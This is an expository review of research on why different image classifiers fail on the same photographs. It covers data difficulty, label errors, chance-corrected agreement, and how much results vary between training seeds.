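ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 have difficulty with almost the same photographs, judged against how much reruns of the same network differ. This comparison is only approximate because Meding and colleagues trained a single DenseNet. Most of the disagreement between the two designs seems to come from random variation in training. Even the base network alone switched between right and wrong on an average of 12.4% of the validation photographs from one training pass to the next, although its accuracy usually changed very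 little.

Thirteen networks, one for each kind of change, were all right on the same 48.2% of the photographs and all wrong on another 14.3%. If their errors were independent and the photographs equally difficult, those shares would be about 0.8% and practically zero. Meding and colleagues call this pattern dichotomous data difficulty, in which most photographs are either "trivial" or "impossible" for the whole group.

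They then repeated the count with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. These included a vision transformer, a network with feedback loops, a heavily compressed network, one that sees only small patches of the picture, one trained without labels, and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the photographs, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. If the models' errors were independent, these shares would be about 10% and 0.01%. The observed shares look similar to those for the 13 networks, but this count is looser because it allows one exception, so the shares that all 11 got right or all 11 got wrong must be smaller.

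Difficulty depends partly on the subject. About 60% of bird photographs were trivial and fewer than 5% impossible, compared with 20% and 10% for tools, containers and miscellaneous objects. Meding and colleagues also asked eight people to describe 300 of the photographs. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on photographs with a clear main object category and 37% on those without one. It was 61% when the object appeared in a normal way and 34% when its position, size or viewpoint was very odd.

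### Does data difficulty hide real differences between models?

Meding and colleagues argue that the trivial and impossible photographs mask differences between models. To test this, they removed both groups from the validation set and recomputed κ on the rest, without retraining the networks. κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They concluded that some of these networks make independent decisions, and that their high agreement on the full set comes from the data.

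This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because removing photographs on which models agree lowers κ by construction. With only two models, the procedure would leave only the photographs on which they disagree. If the two were equally accurate, κ would then be −1 however similar they were, unless they agreed on every photograph and none remained.

With 13 models the effect is smaller but still large. Let d be the share of photographs on which a pair disagrees and s the share that the researchers remove. The pair agrees on every removed photograph, so all its disagreements stay and make up a larger part of a smaller set:

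$$d' = \frac{d}{1-s}, \qquad \kappa' = 1-\frac{d'}{1-c'_{\text{exp}}}$$

The primes mark values after the removal. Two networks with 69% accuracy and a κ of 0.7 disagree on 12.8% of the photographs. Removing the 62.5% on which all 13 networks agree raises this to 34% and lowers κ to about 0.31. A pair that starts with a κ of 0.57 ends at zero. The calculation doesn't depend on why the networks agreed. The removal also multiplies the gaps between pairs by about 2.3, so differences between models look larger even though the networks' answers haven't changed.

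A pair's new κ can be calculated from its original κ, its two accuracies, and how many trivial and impossible photographs the researchers removed. Meding and colleagues deny that the drop is trivial because two networks could still agree or disagree on the remaining photographs, but the original κ already includes all of those disagreements. For the 11 diverse models, the calculation is only approximate if the filter allows one exception, because it then also removes photographs on which one model differs from the rest. But each of those photographs is a disagreement for only the 10 of 55 pairs that include that model, and an agreement for the other 45.

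A κ near zero also doesn't mean that two models have different designs. In the earlier example, runs that differ only in their random seed have a κ of 0.6, but removing the photographs on which all runs agree lowers κ to about zero.

The experiment still shows that much of the overlap on ImageNet comes from photographs on which nearly all networks agree. κ on the full validation set therefore distinguishes poorly between designs, since only about 40% of the photographs are useful for telling them apart. Because the same filter applies to every pair, two networks that keep a clearly higher κ than other pairs of similar accuracy are probably more alike.

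A fairer test would use one group of networks to sort the photographs by difficulty and compute κ only among networks that played no part in the sorting. Choi and colleagues used this kind of split for medical images. The second group should contain several runs of each architecture. If runs of the same architecture agreed on the photographs of middling difficulty but different architectures didn't, then which photographs are hard would really depend on the architecture. If runs of the same architecture also disagreed, the low κ would be mostly due to chance.

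A less demanding option is to correct for the selection with a baseline. Researchers could simulate networks that have realistic accuracies and per-image error rates but are otherwise unrelated, apply the same filter to them, and check whether the real pairs agree more or less than the simulated ones.

Neither correction would remove the large group of photographs that nearly all networks get right or nearly all get wrong, because that group was counted directly, before any filtering. The corrections would only show whether architectures differ systematically on the rest. People can also often guess which photographs the networks miss, which is some evidence, independent of the filter, for a common source of difficulty.

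### Newer networks

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 66 convolutional networks and vision transformers, all trained with ImageNet's labels, on the validation photographs. All 66 misclassified the same 1,892 photographs, or 3.8%. One ResNet-50 in the group misclassified about a quarter of the photographs, so roughly 15% of its errors were common to all 66 networks. The 3.8% is close to the 4.7% for the 66 older models, which predate vision transformers.

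Guo also gave the networks eight new random crops of each of the 1,892 photographs, and they predicted the original label for only 0.7% of the photographs. This test didn't use new models, but it shows that the failures don't depend on one unlucky crop. However, many of the original labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for the whole validation set. According to these labels, 61% of the photographs that all 66 networks missed were originally mislabeled, which leaves roughly 700 that weren't.

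| Study | Classifiers | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues | 66 older ImageNet models | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Meding and colleagues | 13 networks with small changes to one recipe | 48.2% | 14.3% |
| Meding and colleagues | 11 very different models, one exception allowed | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| Guo | 66 convolutional networks and vision transformers | not reported | 3.8% |

These rows aren't directly comparable. A single model that differs from the rest removes an image from either share, so both shares shrink as a study adds models. The share that all models miss also shrinks as accuracy improves.

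*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) suggests that newer networks tend to succeed together on photographs that they relate to the same training examples. It compares CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned without labels) and a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet, each with a simple classifier on top. For each test photograph, it lists the 50 training photographs most similar to it in each network's internal representation. When the lists overlapped by at least 40% on average, all three classifiers were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 24.1% when they overlapped by less than 10%. The comparison doesn't include how often all three failed, so it is weaker evidence about shared failures.

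### A shared order of learning

The overlap is already present early in training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50s, 22 AlexNets and 6 DenseNets on ImageNet and tracked which photographs each network classified correctly as training went on. After the first few passes through the data, either nearly all the ResNet-50s got a given photograph right or nearly all got it wrong, for most photographs. With further training, the networks learned to classify more of the missed photographs correctly, in much the same order.

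To compare architectures, they gave each training photograph an accessibility score, the share of networks that classify it correctly, averaged over training. Photographs that networks learn early and keep getting right have high scores. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50s correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet's final error was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. These correlations are higher than the κ of 0.7 between single networks partly because averaging over many networks removes most of the random variation between them.

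If networks learn photographs in a common order, equally accurate networks would have learned nearly the same ones, which would explain why their errors overlap so much. A weaker network's successes would also be largely a subset of a stronger network's. Hacohen and colleagues observed roughly this with AlexNet and ResNet-50. The ResNet-50s first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

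The order depends partly on the training data. When Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on artificial striped patterns, or on photographs with randomly shuffled labels, the networks no longer shared an order. The order also seems to depend on the learning method. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 pictures in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with that of neural networks. But AdaBoost was also considerably less accurate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of ability.

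Meding and colleagues found similarly high κ even on images of pure random noise, whose classes differed only in how strongly the pixels varied. They deliberately made some of these classes much harder to tell apart than others. Together with the results on striped patterns, this suggests that networks fail alike when some items are reliably harder than others, whether or not the images are natural.

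Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, measured difficulty by counting how often a network forgot a training picture, meaning that it classified the picture correctly and later got it wrong. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 never forgot 31.3% of the pictures in any of five runs. These were mostly plain views, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most often forgotten pictures looked unusual or ambiguous. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random, the pictures with false labels were among the most forgotten.

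The ranking carried over to other architectures reasonably well. Many of the pictures that were unforgettable for the ResNet-18 were also unforgettable for a small network with two convolutional layers. Toneva and colleagues also discarded the 30% of training pictures that the ResNet-18 forgot least, and a larger WideResNet trained on the rest performed almost as well as with the full set. This second result is less direct, since it shows that the WideResNet could be trained without those pictures, but not that they were easy for it to classify.

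### The same pattern outside photographs

*Ten Architectures, One Error* tested ten classifiers on identifying the land cover at each point of a hyperspectral image of farmland. They included convolutional networks, transformers and two models that are not neural networks, a support vector machine and a random forest. In the set of runs mentioned earlier, all ten were right on 16,394 of the 39,191 test pixels, or 42%, and all ten were wrong on 1,779, or 4.5%. The number of pixels fell to a minimum at six failing models and rose again at nine and ten, the same pattern of peaks at both ends as on ImageNet. The four most accurate models used very different methods, but their errors overlapped more than average.

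This study also comes closer to the missing test of whether shared failures persist after retraining. Of those 1,779 pixels, every model misclassified 1,156, about two thirds, in all five sets of runs, each with a different seed. Only eight of the ten methods changed between runs, because the other two give the same result whatever the seed. But all the pixels come from one scene, and neighbouring pixels in a field look almost the same, so the 1,156 failures may amount to only a few independent cases.

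Language models also share errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer or base architecture, or if both were more accurate. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

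## Shared failures that come from wrong or ambiguous labels

In all the counts of shared errors so far, a prediction is an error if it differs from the dataset's label, even when the label is wrong. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a digital watch that is labeled "stopwatch" in ImageNet. If ten classifiers all answer "digital watch", the measured overlap of their errors rises, although all ten are right.

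Wrong labels don't always produce shared failures, because a network trained on similar labels can learn the annotators' mistakes. When Volkov and colleagues relabeled ImageNet's validation set, they judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. About 4,150 of the mislabeled photographs show an object from another ImageNet class, and the rest show no object from any ImageNet class. Their accuracy figures for EVA-02, a large vision transformer, imply that it correctly named an object in about a third of those 4,150 photographs and repeated the wrong label on at least another third. Scoring against the original labels therefore counts EVA-02's mistakes as correct about as often as it counts its correct answers as mistakes, and the network's overall accuracy is almost the same under either set of labels.

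A correct label can also cause shared failures when a photograph shows several objects. Volkov and colleagues point out that the label usually comes from the search query that found the picture, which may not match the most prominent object. One ImageNet photograph, labeled "ox", shows an ox near a barn and a fence. If the label had been "fence", most models would probably still have answered "ox" and failed together. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in a third of the validation photographs. Earlier relabeling projects put the share between 11% and 22%, partly because it depends on how small an object annotators record.

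Some classes are also nearly identical. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", so even a perfect classifier has to guess which name the label uses. Models trained on the same photographs tend to guess alike, so they tend to fail on the same images. Suppose that 60% of the training photographs of a certain kind of computer are labeled "laptop" and 40% "notebook computer". A network lowers its loss by giving "laptop" the higher probability every time, so every well-trained network will miss the same 40% of such photographs in the test set. The ten classes on which Meding and colleagues' base network did worst included "notebook computer" and "screen, CRT screen", which is easy to confuse with "monitor".

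The clearest case is photographs that appear in both the training set and the validation set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) found 797 validation photographs with exact copies in the training set, and in every case the two copies had different labels. A network trained on ImageNet therefore learns an answer for these photographs that the test counts as wrong. A ResNet-50 got 27% of them right, compared with 76% of the whole validation set. After retraining without the copies, it got 40% right. But when Vasudevan and colleagues accepted any valid label, the original network got 80% right among the duplicated photographs they could check.

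### Finding the faulty labels

Researchers have looked for wrong or ambiguous labels in three main ways. The first is to flag candidates with an algorithm. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses confident learning, which compares each label with a trained model's class probabilities. Roughly, the algorithm flags a photograph if the model gives another class at least as much probability as it typically gives that class on photographs labeled with it. For ImageNet, the algorithm flagged 5,440 validation photographs, and workers confirmed errors in a little over half of them, or 5.8% of the validation set. This is a lower bound, since the algorithm can't find a wrong label to which the model also gives a high probability.

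The second approach is to relabel every photograph and accept several answers. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues used a set of models to propose classes for each photograph, and human raters accepted or rejected them. Volkov and colleagues instead had trained annotators draw a box around every noticeable object, with model predictions as optional hints. Among the photographs that all 66 of Guo's classifiers miss, the original label is wrong for 69% according to Beyer and colleagues' labels and 61% according to Volkov and colleagues' newer labels.

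However, the two relabelings often differ on which labels are wrong. They match on 86% of photographs, but mostly on ones where the original label is accepted in both. Of the 9,858 photographs marked as mislabeled in at least one relabeling, only 3,008 are marked in both. The κ between the two sets of judgments, computed as for two classifiers, is only about 0.39. The share of failures attributed to labels therefore depends on who did the relabeling.

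Expert review is slower but covers subtler cases. Vasudevan and colleagues tested ViT-3B, a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters, on 20,000 validation photographs for which earlier reviewers had recorded several valid answers. The model still made 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers studied each class's definition and example photographs, searched the web for context, and discussed cases on which they disagreed. They decided that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label. One of these photographs is labeled "dough" and shows an unbaked bagel. The reviewers called about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes major, meaning that the answer would be obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes.

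### Sorting the errors of 962 models

Expert review is too slow for hundreds of models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, built a program that imitates the panel and ran it on 962. The program checks each error against a series of explanations, from the most to the least excusable, and stops at the first that fits:

1. The predicted class means the same as the label or includes it, as "tusker" includes "African elephant".
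2. The prediction names another object that reviewers found in the photograph.
3. The prediction and a valid label belong to the same group of easily confused classes. Peychev and colleagues defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. The model has named the nearest ImageNet class to an object that has no class of its own. The program looks for the predicted kind of object in the ten most similar training photographs, then uses CLIP to test whether a name outside ImageNet fits better.
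5. The photograph is on Vasudevan and colleagues' list of unusual examples of a class.
6. The predicted object is absent but often appears together with the labeled one, as skis do with ski masks.

The first two steps remove answers that were not really wrong. Missing labels alone account for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Errors that remain after all six steps count as severe failures. For the best models, these make up about 5% of top-1 errors, or 15% of the errors that remain once any valid label is accepted.

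More accurate models make fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of those mistakes are severe. For photographs of man-made objects, this share falls about three times as fast once top-1 accuracy passes 80%. At the same accuracy, models trained on larger datasets made fewer severe errors, while architecture made little difference.

The exact share depends on what counts as severe. Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, the program left 62 unexplained, whereas the human panel called about 155 major. Answering "ski" because there is snow in the photograph is explainable but still a real mistake, and other models may well make it too. The program also sorts each model's errors separately, so it doesn't measure how many errors the models share.

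### Do label errors explain the always-missed photographs?

Meding and colleagues concluded that label errors enlarge the group of photographs that every network misses but don't cause it. They relied on the confident-learning list, which contains about 2,900 errors. All 13 of their networks missed the same set of about 7,150 photographs, so even if every error on the list were in this set, more than 4,200 photographs without a listed error would remain.

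That list is too short, since Volkov and colleagues found about twice as many wrong labels. But Guo's results support Meding and colleagues' conclusion for a group of that size. At least 40 of Guo's 66 classifiers missed the same 7,303 photographs, and 38% of these had wrong labels according to Volkov and colleagues. Wrong labels therefore explain many of the failures in such a group, but not most of them.

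Most of the photographs that all 66 classifiers miss are mislabeled. Guo explains that each model added to the comparison gets some of the correctly labeled photographs right, which removes them from the group that every model misses, while the mislabeled ones mostly stay. Each time adding models halves the group, the share of wrong labels in it grows by a factor of about 1.34.

| Photographs missed by | Number | Original label wrong |
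|---|---|---|
| (whole validation set) | 50,000 | 11% |
| at least 40 of 66 classifiers | 7,303 | 38% |
| at least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% |
| all 66 | 1,892 | 61% |

The percentages leave out photographs on which the annotators were unsure. Wrong labels also account for a larger share of mistakes in more accurate models, rising from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate of the 66. On CIFAR-10, where the best classifiers make very few real mistakes, one of Guo's strictest comparisons left only 13 pictures, and 7 of them were mislabeled. A count of photographs that every strong model misses is therefore weak evidence of a shared blind spot until someone has checked the labels.

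Even among photographs whose labels seem correct, networks tend to be less accurate on the ambiguous ones. After Meding and colleagues removed known label errors from the photographs that people described, the number of object categories people saw in a photograph still correlated at −0.37 with the networks' accuracy on it.

### When experts also fail

Medical images allow a different kind of check on labels, because a laboratory test can often confirm them. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five convolutional networks to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion in magnified photographs. They trained each network five times on different parts of the data so that they could test every image on networks that hadn't trained on it. All five networks missed the same 823 images. To estimate how many images all five would miss by chance, Cino and colleagues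 shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, and usually found between 0 and 3.

Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They didn't see the labels.

| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the label | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Agreement with the label (Cohen's κ) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
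| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' κ) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

Fleiss' κ extends the chance-corrected comparison to more than two people. Among the difficult images, the majority diagnosis was wrong for every basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

The dermatologists also disagreed more with one another on the difficult images. Wrong labels would be a more natural explanation if they had mostly agreed on a different diagnosis. Cino and colleagues traced the source of the label for 254 difficult images, and a tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. For most of these images, the label is probably right but the photograph doesn't show enough to establish it. Blur is part of the reason. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too poor to diagnose, and such images were more common in the difficult group.

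Cino and colleagues chose as controls only images that every network got right, so the contrast between the difficult cases and the controls is probably larger than it would be if the controls were ordinary images. The dermatologists still diagnosed nearly a third of the difficult cases correctly, so some of those images contain usable information that the networks missed.

### What remains after cleaning the labels

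Wrong or ambiguous labels clearly don't explain every shared failure on ImageNet's validation set. Of the photographs that all 66 of Guo's classifiers miss and that the annotators could decide, 26% have a correct label but show several labeled objects. Another 204, or 11%, show a single, correctly labeled object. Those 204 are only 0.4% of the validation set, but requiring every model to fail is an extreme criterion.

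Guo therefore also looked at the photographs that at least 50 of the 66 models misclassify, and kept the 444 that both relabelings confirm as showing only the labeled class. On these, 36 models not used in the selection averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 79% on the full set. The photographs are therefore hard for new models too, even though their labels passed two independent checks.

Vasudevan and colleagues' expert review supports the same conclusion. After they extended the review to a second model, Greedy Soups, that model had 249 remaining mistakes and ViT-3B had 378. Their counts imply that the two models gave the same wrong answer on 143 photographs. Unrelated errors would coincide on about 5, so κ is at least 0.45. They also collected 68 major mistakes shared by at least three of four differently trained models. A newer model, a fine-tuned CoCa, got 42 of the 68 right, so many of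 these failures were not permanent.

The result is similar on ImageNet-V2. All 66 classifiers miss 726 of its photographs, and 67% of these are mislabeled, according to a human relabeling that Guo used. But the 36 other models also did poorly on 265 photographs that have verified labels and that at least 50 of the classifiers miss. Their average accuracy was 45% on these photographs, compared with 72% on the whole set.

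For the other test sets, nobody has measured how much of the overlap comes from labels. One annotator checked a sample of 200 ImageNet-A photographs and judged the label wrong in 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to decide. That is no higher than on ImageNet, perhaps because people had already removed unclear photographs when building ImageNet-A. The share of wrong labels in the full sample could be from 7% to 37%, depending on the 60 undecided cases.

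Label error rates for ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have only been estimated indirectly. Volkov and colleagues took two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and counted how often they agreed with each other but not with the label. They then subtracted the rate at which such shared answers are wrong on ImageNet and treated the rest as label errors. This gives at least 2.3% wrong labels for ObjectNet, 1.5% for ImageNet-R and 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch. The same method gives 4.4% for ImageNet-V2, where the human relabeling found 11.9%, so the estimates may be far too low. They could also be too high, because if the two models share more real mistakes on these harder images than on ImageNet, the method counts the extra mistakes as label errors.

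## What changes when only the random seed changes

Retraining a network with a new random seed barely changes its accuracy on ImageNet but does change which photographs it misclassifies. On some other test sets, the accuracy changes too. Features of the test set such as wrong labels and half-hidden objects therefore can't fully determine which photographs a network misclassifies, because they stay the same across seeds.

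D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with identical settings except for the seed. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger ResNet pretrained on Google's JFT-300M image collection, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on ImageNet 30 times, always from the same pretrained weights. The BiT runs also used three different methods of choosing initial values, so their differences aren't purely due to the seed.

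The table gives the average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. The last four rows are ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest strength.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
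| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The ResNet-50s score nearly the same on ImageNet, but the standard deviation of their scores is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, about a third of the runs score below 17.3% or above 22.1%.

The spread is much smaller on ObjectNet, the only set of natural out-of-distribution photographs in the table. ResNet-50's accuracy is 50 points lower there than on ImageNet, but the runs differ by only a few tenths of a point. Every run shares nearly all of the drop, which suggests a mismatch between the training and test data. Underspecification appears only in the small differences in accuracy between runs, although runs with equal accuracy could still misclassify different photographs.

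Even a spread of 0.2 points can be more than luck. D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to compare the observed spread with the spread that would arise if the errors fell at random among the runs. On ObjectNet, chance would rarely produce so large a spread (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.000, after rounding, for BiT), so some runs are better than others. On ImageNet, chance would often produce the observed spread (p = 0.203 and 0.474), so there is no sign that some runs are better.

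They found a similar pattern in a medical task. Ten networks that grade photographs of the retina varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the smaller sample didn't easily explain the difference.

### Do seeds disagree more on ObjectNet?

D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two runs give the same photograph different labels, and found that this happens far more often on ObjectNet. The runs also make far more errors there. Dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate gives a rough idea of how much of the increase is due to the higher error rate alone.

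| Runs and test set | Disagreement | Error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 16.0% | 24.1% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 74.1% | 0.69 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 6.4% | 13.8% | 0.46 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 25.3% | 48.0% | 0.53 |

For ResNet-50, disagreement per error hardly changes, so most of the rise in disagreement follows the higher error rate. For BiT, disagreement per error rises by about 14%, far less than the fourfold rise in disagreement itself. The choice of classes also affects disagreement. On ImageNet photographs from only the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 runs already disagreed on 24.5% and the BiT runs on 9.4%.

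This disagreement compares labels, so it includes photographs to which the two runs give different wrong labels. The figures therefore overstate how often one run is right and the other wrong, but they still set a lower limit on κ. Between seeds, κ is at least 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.73 for BiT on ImageNet, and at least 0.49 for BiT on ObjectNet. ResNet-50's label disagreement on ObjectNet is too high to give a useful limit.

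### One biased coin per image

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, describes the errors of repeated training runs as independent flips of biased coins. Each test image has its own coin, which comes up "miss" with probability ε, the image's error rate over many runs. Each run flips every coin once.

If this is right, the spread in accuracy follows from the error rates alone. A single flip has a variance of ε(1 − ε), so the variance of the accuracy on n images is

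$$\text{Var}_{\text{coins}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 to test whether the random variation between runs affects each test image independently. The fully trained networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. If each image had its own fixed probability of being classified correctly, independent of the other images, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points.

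Independence also held for pairs of pictures. In one example, 36.2% of the runs got one picture right and 60.7% the other. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Of nearly 50 million pairs, only five deviated from independence by at least two percentage points.

If every picture had the same 5.6% chance of an error, the predicted variance between runs would be about 2.5 times as large. Real runs vary less because most pictures get the same result, right or wrong, in nearly every run.

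The independence Jordan describes is between errors on different pictures within one run. Errors in different runs are still related, because each picture has the same chance ε of being missed in every run, so runs tend to miss the same risky pictures. Since κ between seeds depends on how much ε varies across pictures, the variance in error rate that independence predicts equals m(1 − m)(1 − κ)/n, where m is the average error rate and n is the number of test pictures. Jordan's CIFAR-10 figures then imply a κ of about 0.60.

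### Separating luck from quality

The best and worst of the 60,000 fully trained networks differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. To find out whether the highest-scoring ones were better classifiers, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

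Luck with one set of pictures doesn't carry over to new ones, but quality does. If some runs are really better, they miss slightly fewer pictures everywhere, so their errors on different pictures rise and fall together from run to run. The accuracy then varies more than the coins predict. Jordan proves that this excess, after a small rescaling, is an unbiased estimate of how much the runs' true accuracies vary, meaning their accuracies on an unlimited supply of similar images:

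$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}_{\text{observed}} - \text{Var}_{\text{coins}}\right)$$

For fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, this gives a real standard deviation of 0.033 points. After four passes through the training data, the coin model predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56, of which Jordan attributes 0.52 to real differences between networks. (Standard deviations combine by adding their squares, so 0.22 and 0.52 give 0.56.) The coin model therefore fits networks that have finished training but not ones stopped early.

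Jordan then trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and estimated the real spread on five test sets.

| Test set | Real standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The observed standard deviation on the validation set was 0.118 points, so real differences account for only about 8% of the variance. The remaining 92% implies a κ of about 0.69 between seeds. When Meding and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 and measured κ directly, they got nearly the same value, about 0.7.

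### When whole runs are better or worse

The runs differ about as much on ImageNet-V2, which was collected by repeating ImageNet's own procedure, as on the validation set. They differ considerably more on the other three sets. On ImageNet-Sketch, Jordan estimates that a group of 50 runs will on average contain two whose true accuracies differ by more than one percentage point.

In permutation tests, D'Amour and colleagues also found real differences between runs on ObjectNet but not on ImageNet. The same images are risky across runs, but which of them a particular run misses is partly chance. On some shifted test sets, a run can also be slightly better or worse overall than the others.

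This last effect is tiny for any single image. The estimated variance on ImageNet-Sketch equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two different sketches, which is only about 0.000007, so knowing that a run missed one sketch barely helps predict whether it will miss another. The effect becomes visible only when errors are summed over tens of thousands of sketches. It therefore matters for comparing accuracies but hardly changes which images two runs both miss.

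Pixelation is a more extreme case. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 19.7%, independent chance errors on each image could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. D'Amour and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so nearly all of it must reflect real differences between the runs. Accuracy on some corruptions also does not follow the steady relationship with ImageNet accuracy that researchers see on many natural shifts.

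In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), eight ResNet-18s trained with the same method for resisting corruption scored between 68.2% and 68.5% on ImageNet but between 34.2% and 37.6% on ImageNet-C. On corrupted photographs from ImageNet-V2, the eight runs ranked in the same order, apart from one tie. Because these are different photographs, the ranking must reflect the quality of the runs, by the same logic as Jordan's comparison of two halves. The best and worst seeds differ by 3.4 points on ImageNet-C, more than the method's average gain of 2.5 points over the standard network, although the paper calls the variation between seeds minimal.

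A run that does well under one distribution shift won't necessarily do well under another. Among Jordan's ResNet-18s, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, but only 0.1% of the variance in accuracy on ObjectNet. The seed seems to affect how well a network classifies certain kinds of image, rather than how robust it is in general.

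Jordan also found that accuracy on the ImageNet validation set poorly predicted accuracy on other test sets, as did D'Amour and colleagues. This is less informative than it looks, because if only about 8% of the variance in validation accuracy reflects real differences between models, validation accuracy could explain at most about 8% of the variance on another test set, even if the true accuracies were perfectly related.

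Jordan doesn't know why the real spread grows under distribution shift. One possible explanation comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who studied logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. When test inputs lie outside the range of the training data, their classifier's answers depend more on its initial weights, which differ from run to run. Jordan's results fit this theory but don't test the mechanism in neural networks.

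### How little it takes to change the outcome

Jordan varied the initial weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to the training images one at a time, with 4,000 CIFAR-10 runs for each setting. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three did. Varying any one of the three was enough to produce the full spread, so their effects don't add up.

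Multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training has almost the same effect as changing the seed. Jordan made this change in one of two runs with the same seed. After 128 passes through the training data, the two networks gave different labels to 5.14% of the test pictures on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. This sensitivity would explain why Meding and colleagues saw about the same overlap whether they changed the starting weights or only let the graphics card's arithmetic vary.

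In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that networks are most sensitive to small changes early in training. They copied a partly trained network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both versions with the same data order and other random choices. Changing a single weight reliably made the two versions diverge if the change came early in training, but not if it came later. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But they measured divergence by comparing the two versions' weights and internal activity, and by the loss of networks with weights halfway between the two, so their results don't show how many photographs the two versions classify differently.

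### Searching for a lucky seed

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds to look for unusually good and bad ones. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Picard points out that researchers in the field would consider a gap of this size a significant improvement.

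These extremes are about what a bell curve would produce, and no seed stands out from the rest. In 10,000 draws, the highest and lowest values typically lie almost four standard deviations from the average, here roughly 89.1% and 90.9%. The same is true of Picard's ImageNet experiment, where he fine-tuned each of three pretrained networks with 50 seeds. The standard deviations were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points.

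Picard observed that the spread in accuracy between seeds on CIFAR-10 doesn't shrink once training has converged, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better. But chance alone also produces a lasting spread. Jordan split the test set and found that in fully trained networks, most of the better seeds' advantage disappears on new pictures. Picard's 10,000 runs lasted only 30 seconds each, so some of the differences between them could be real, as in Jordan's shortened runs.

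Picard's warning about published results holds either way. Researchers who try many small variations and report the best score are in effect searching for a lucky seed, even if they never deliberately change the seed. Their result will then overstate the accuracy others can expect on new photographs.

### Large pretrained models

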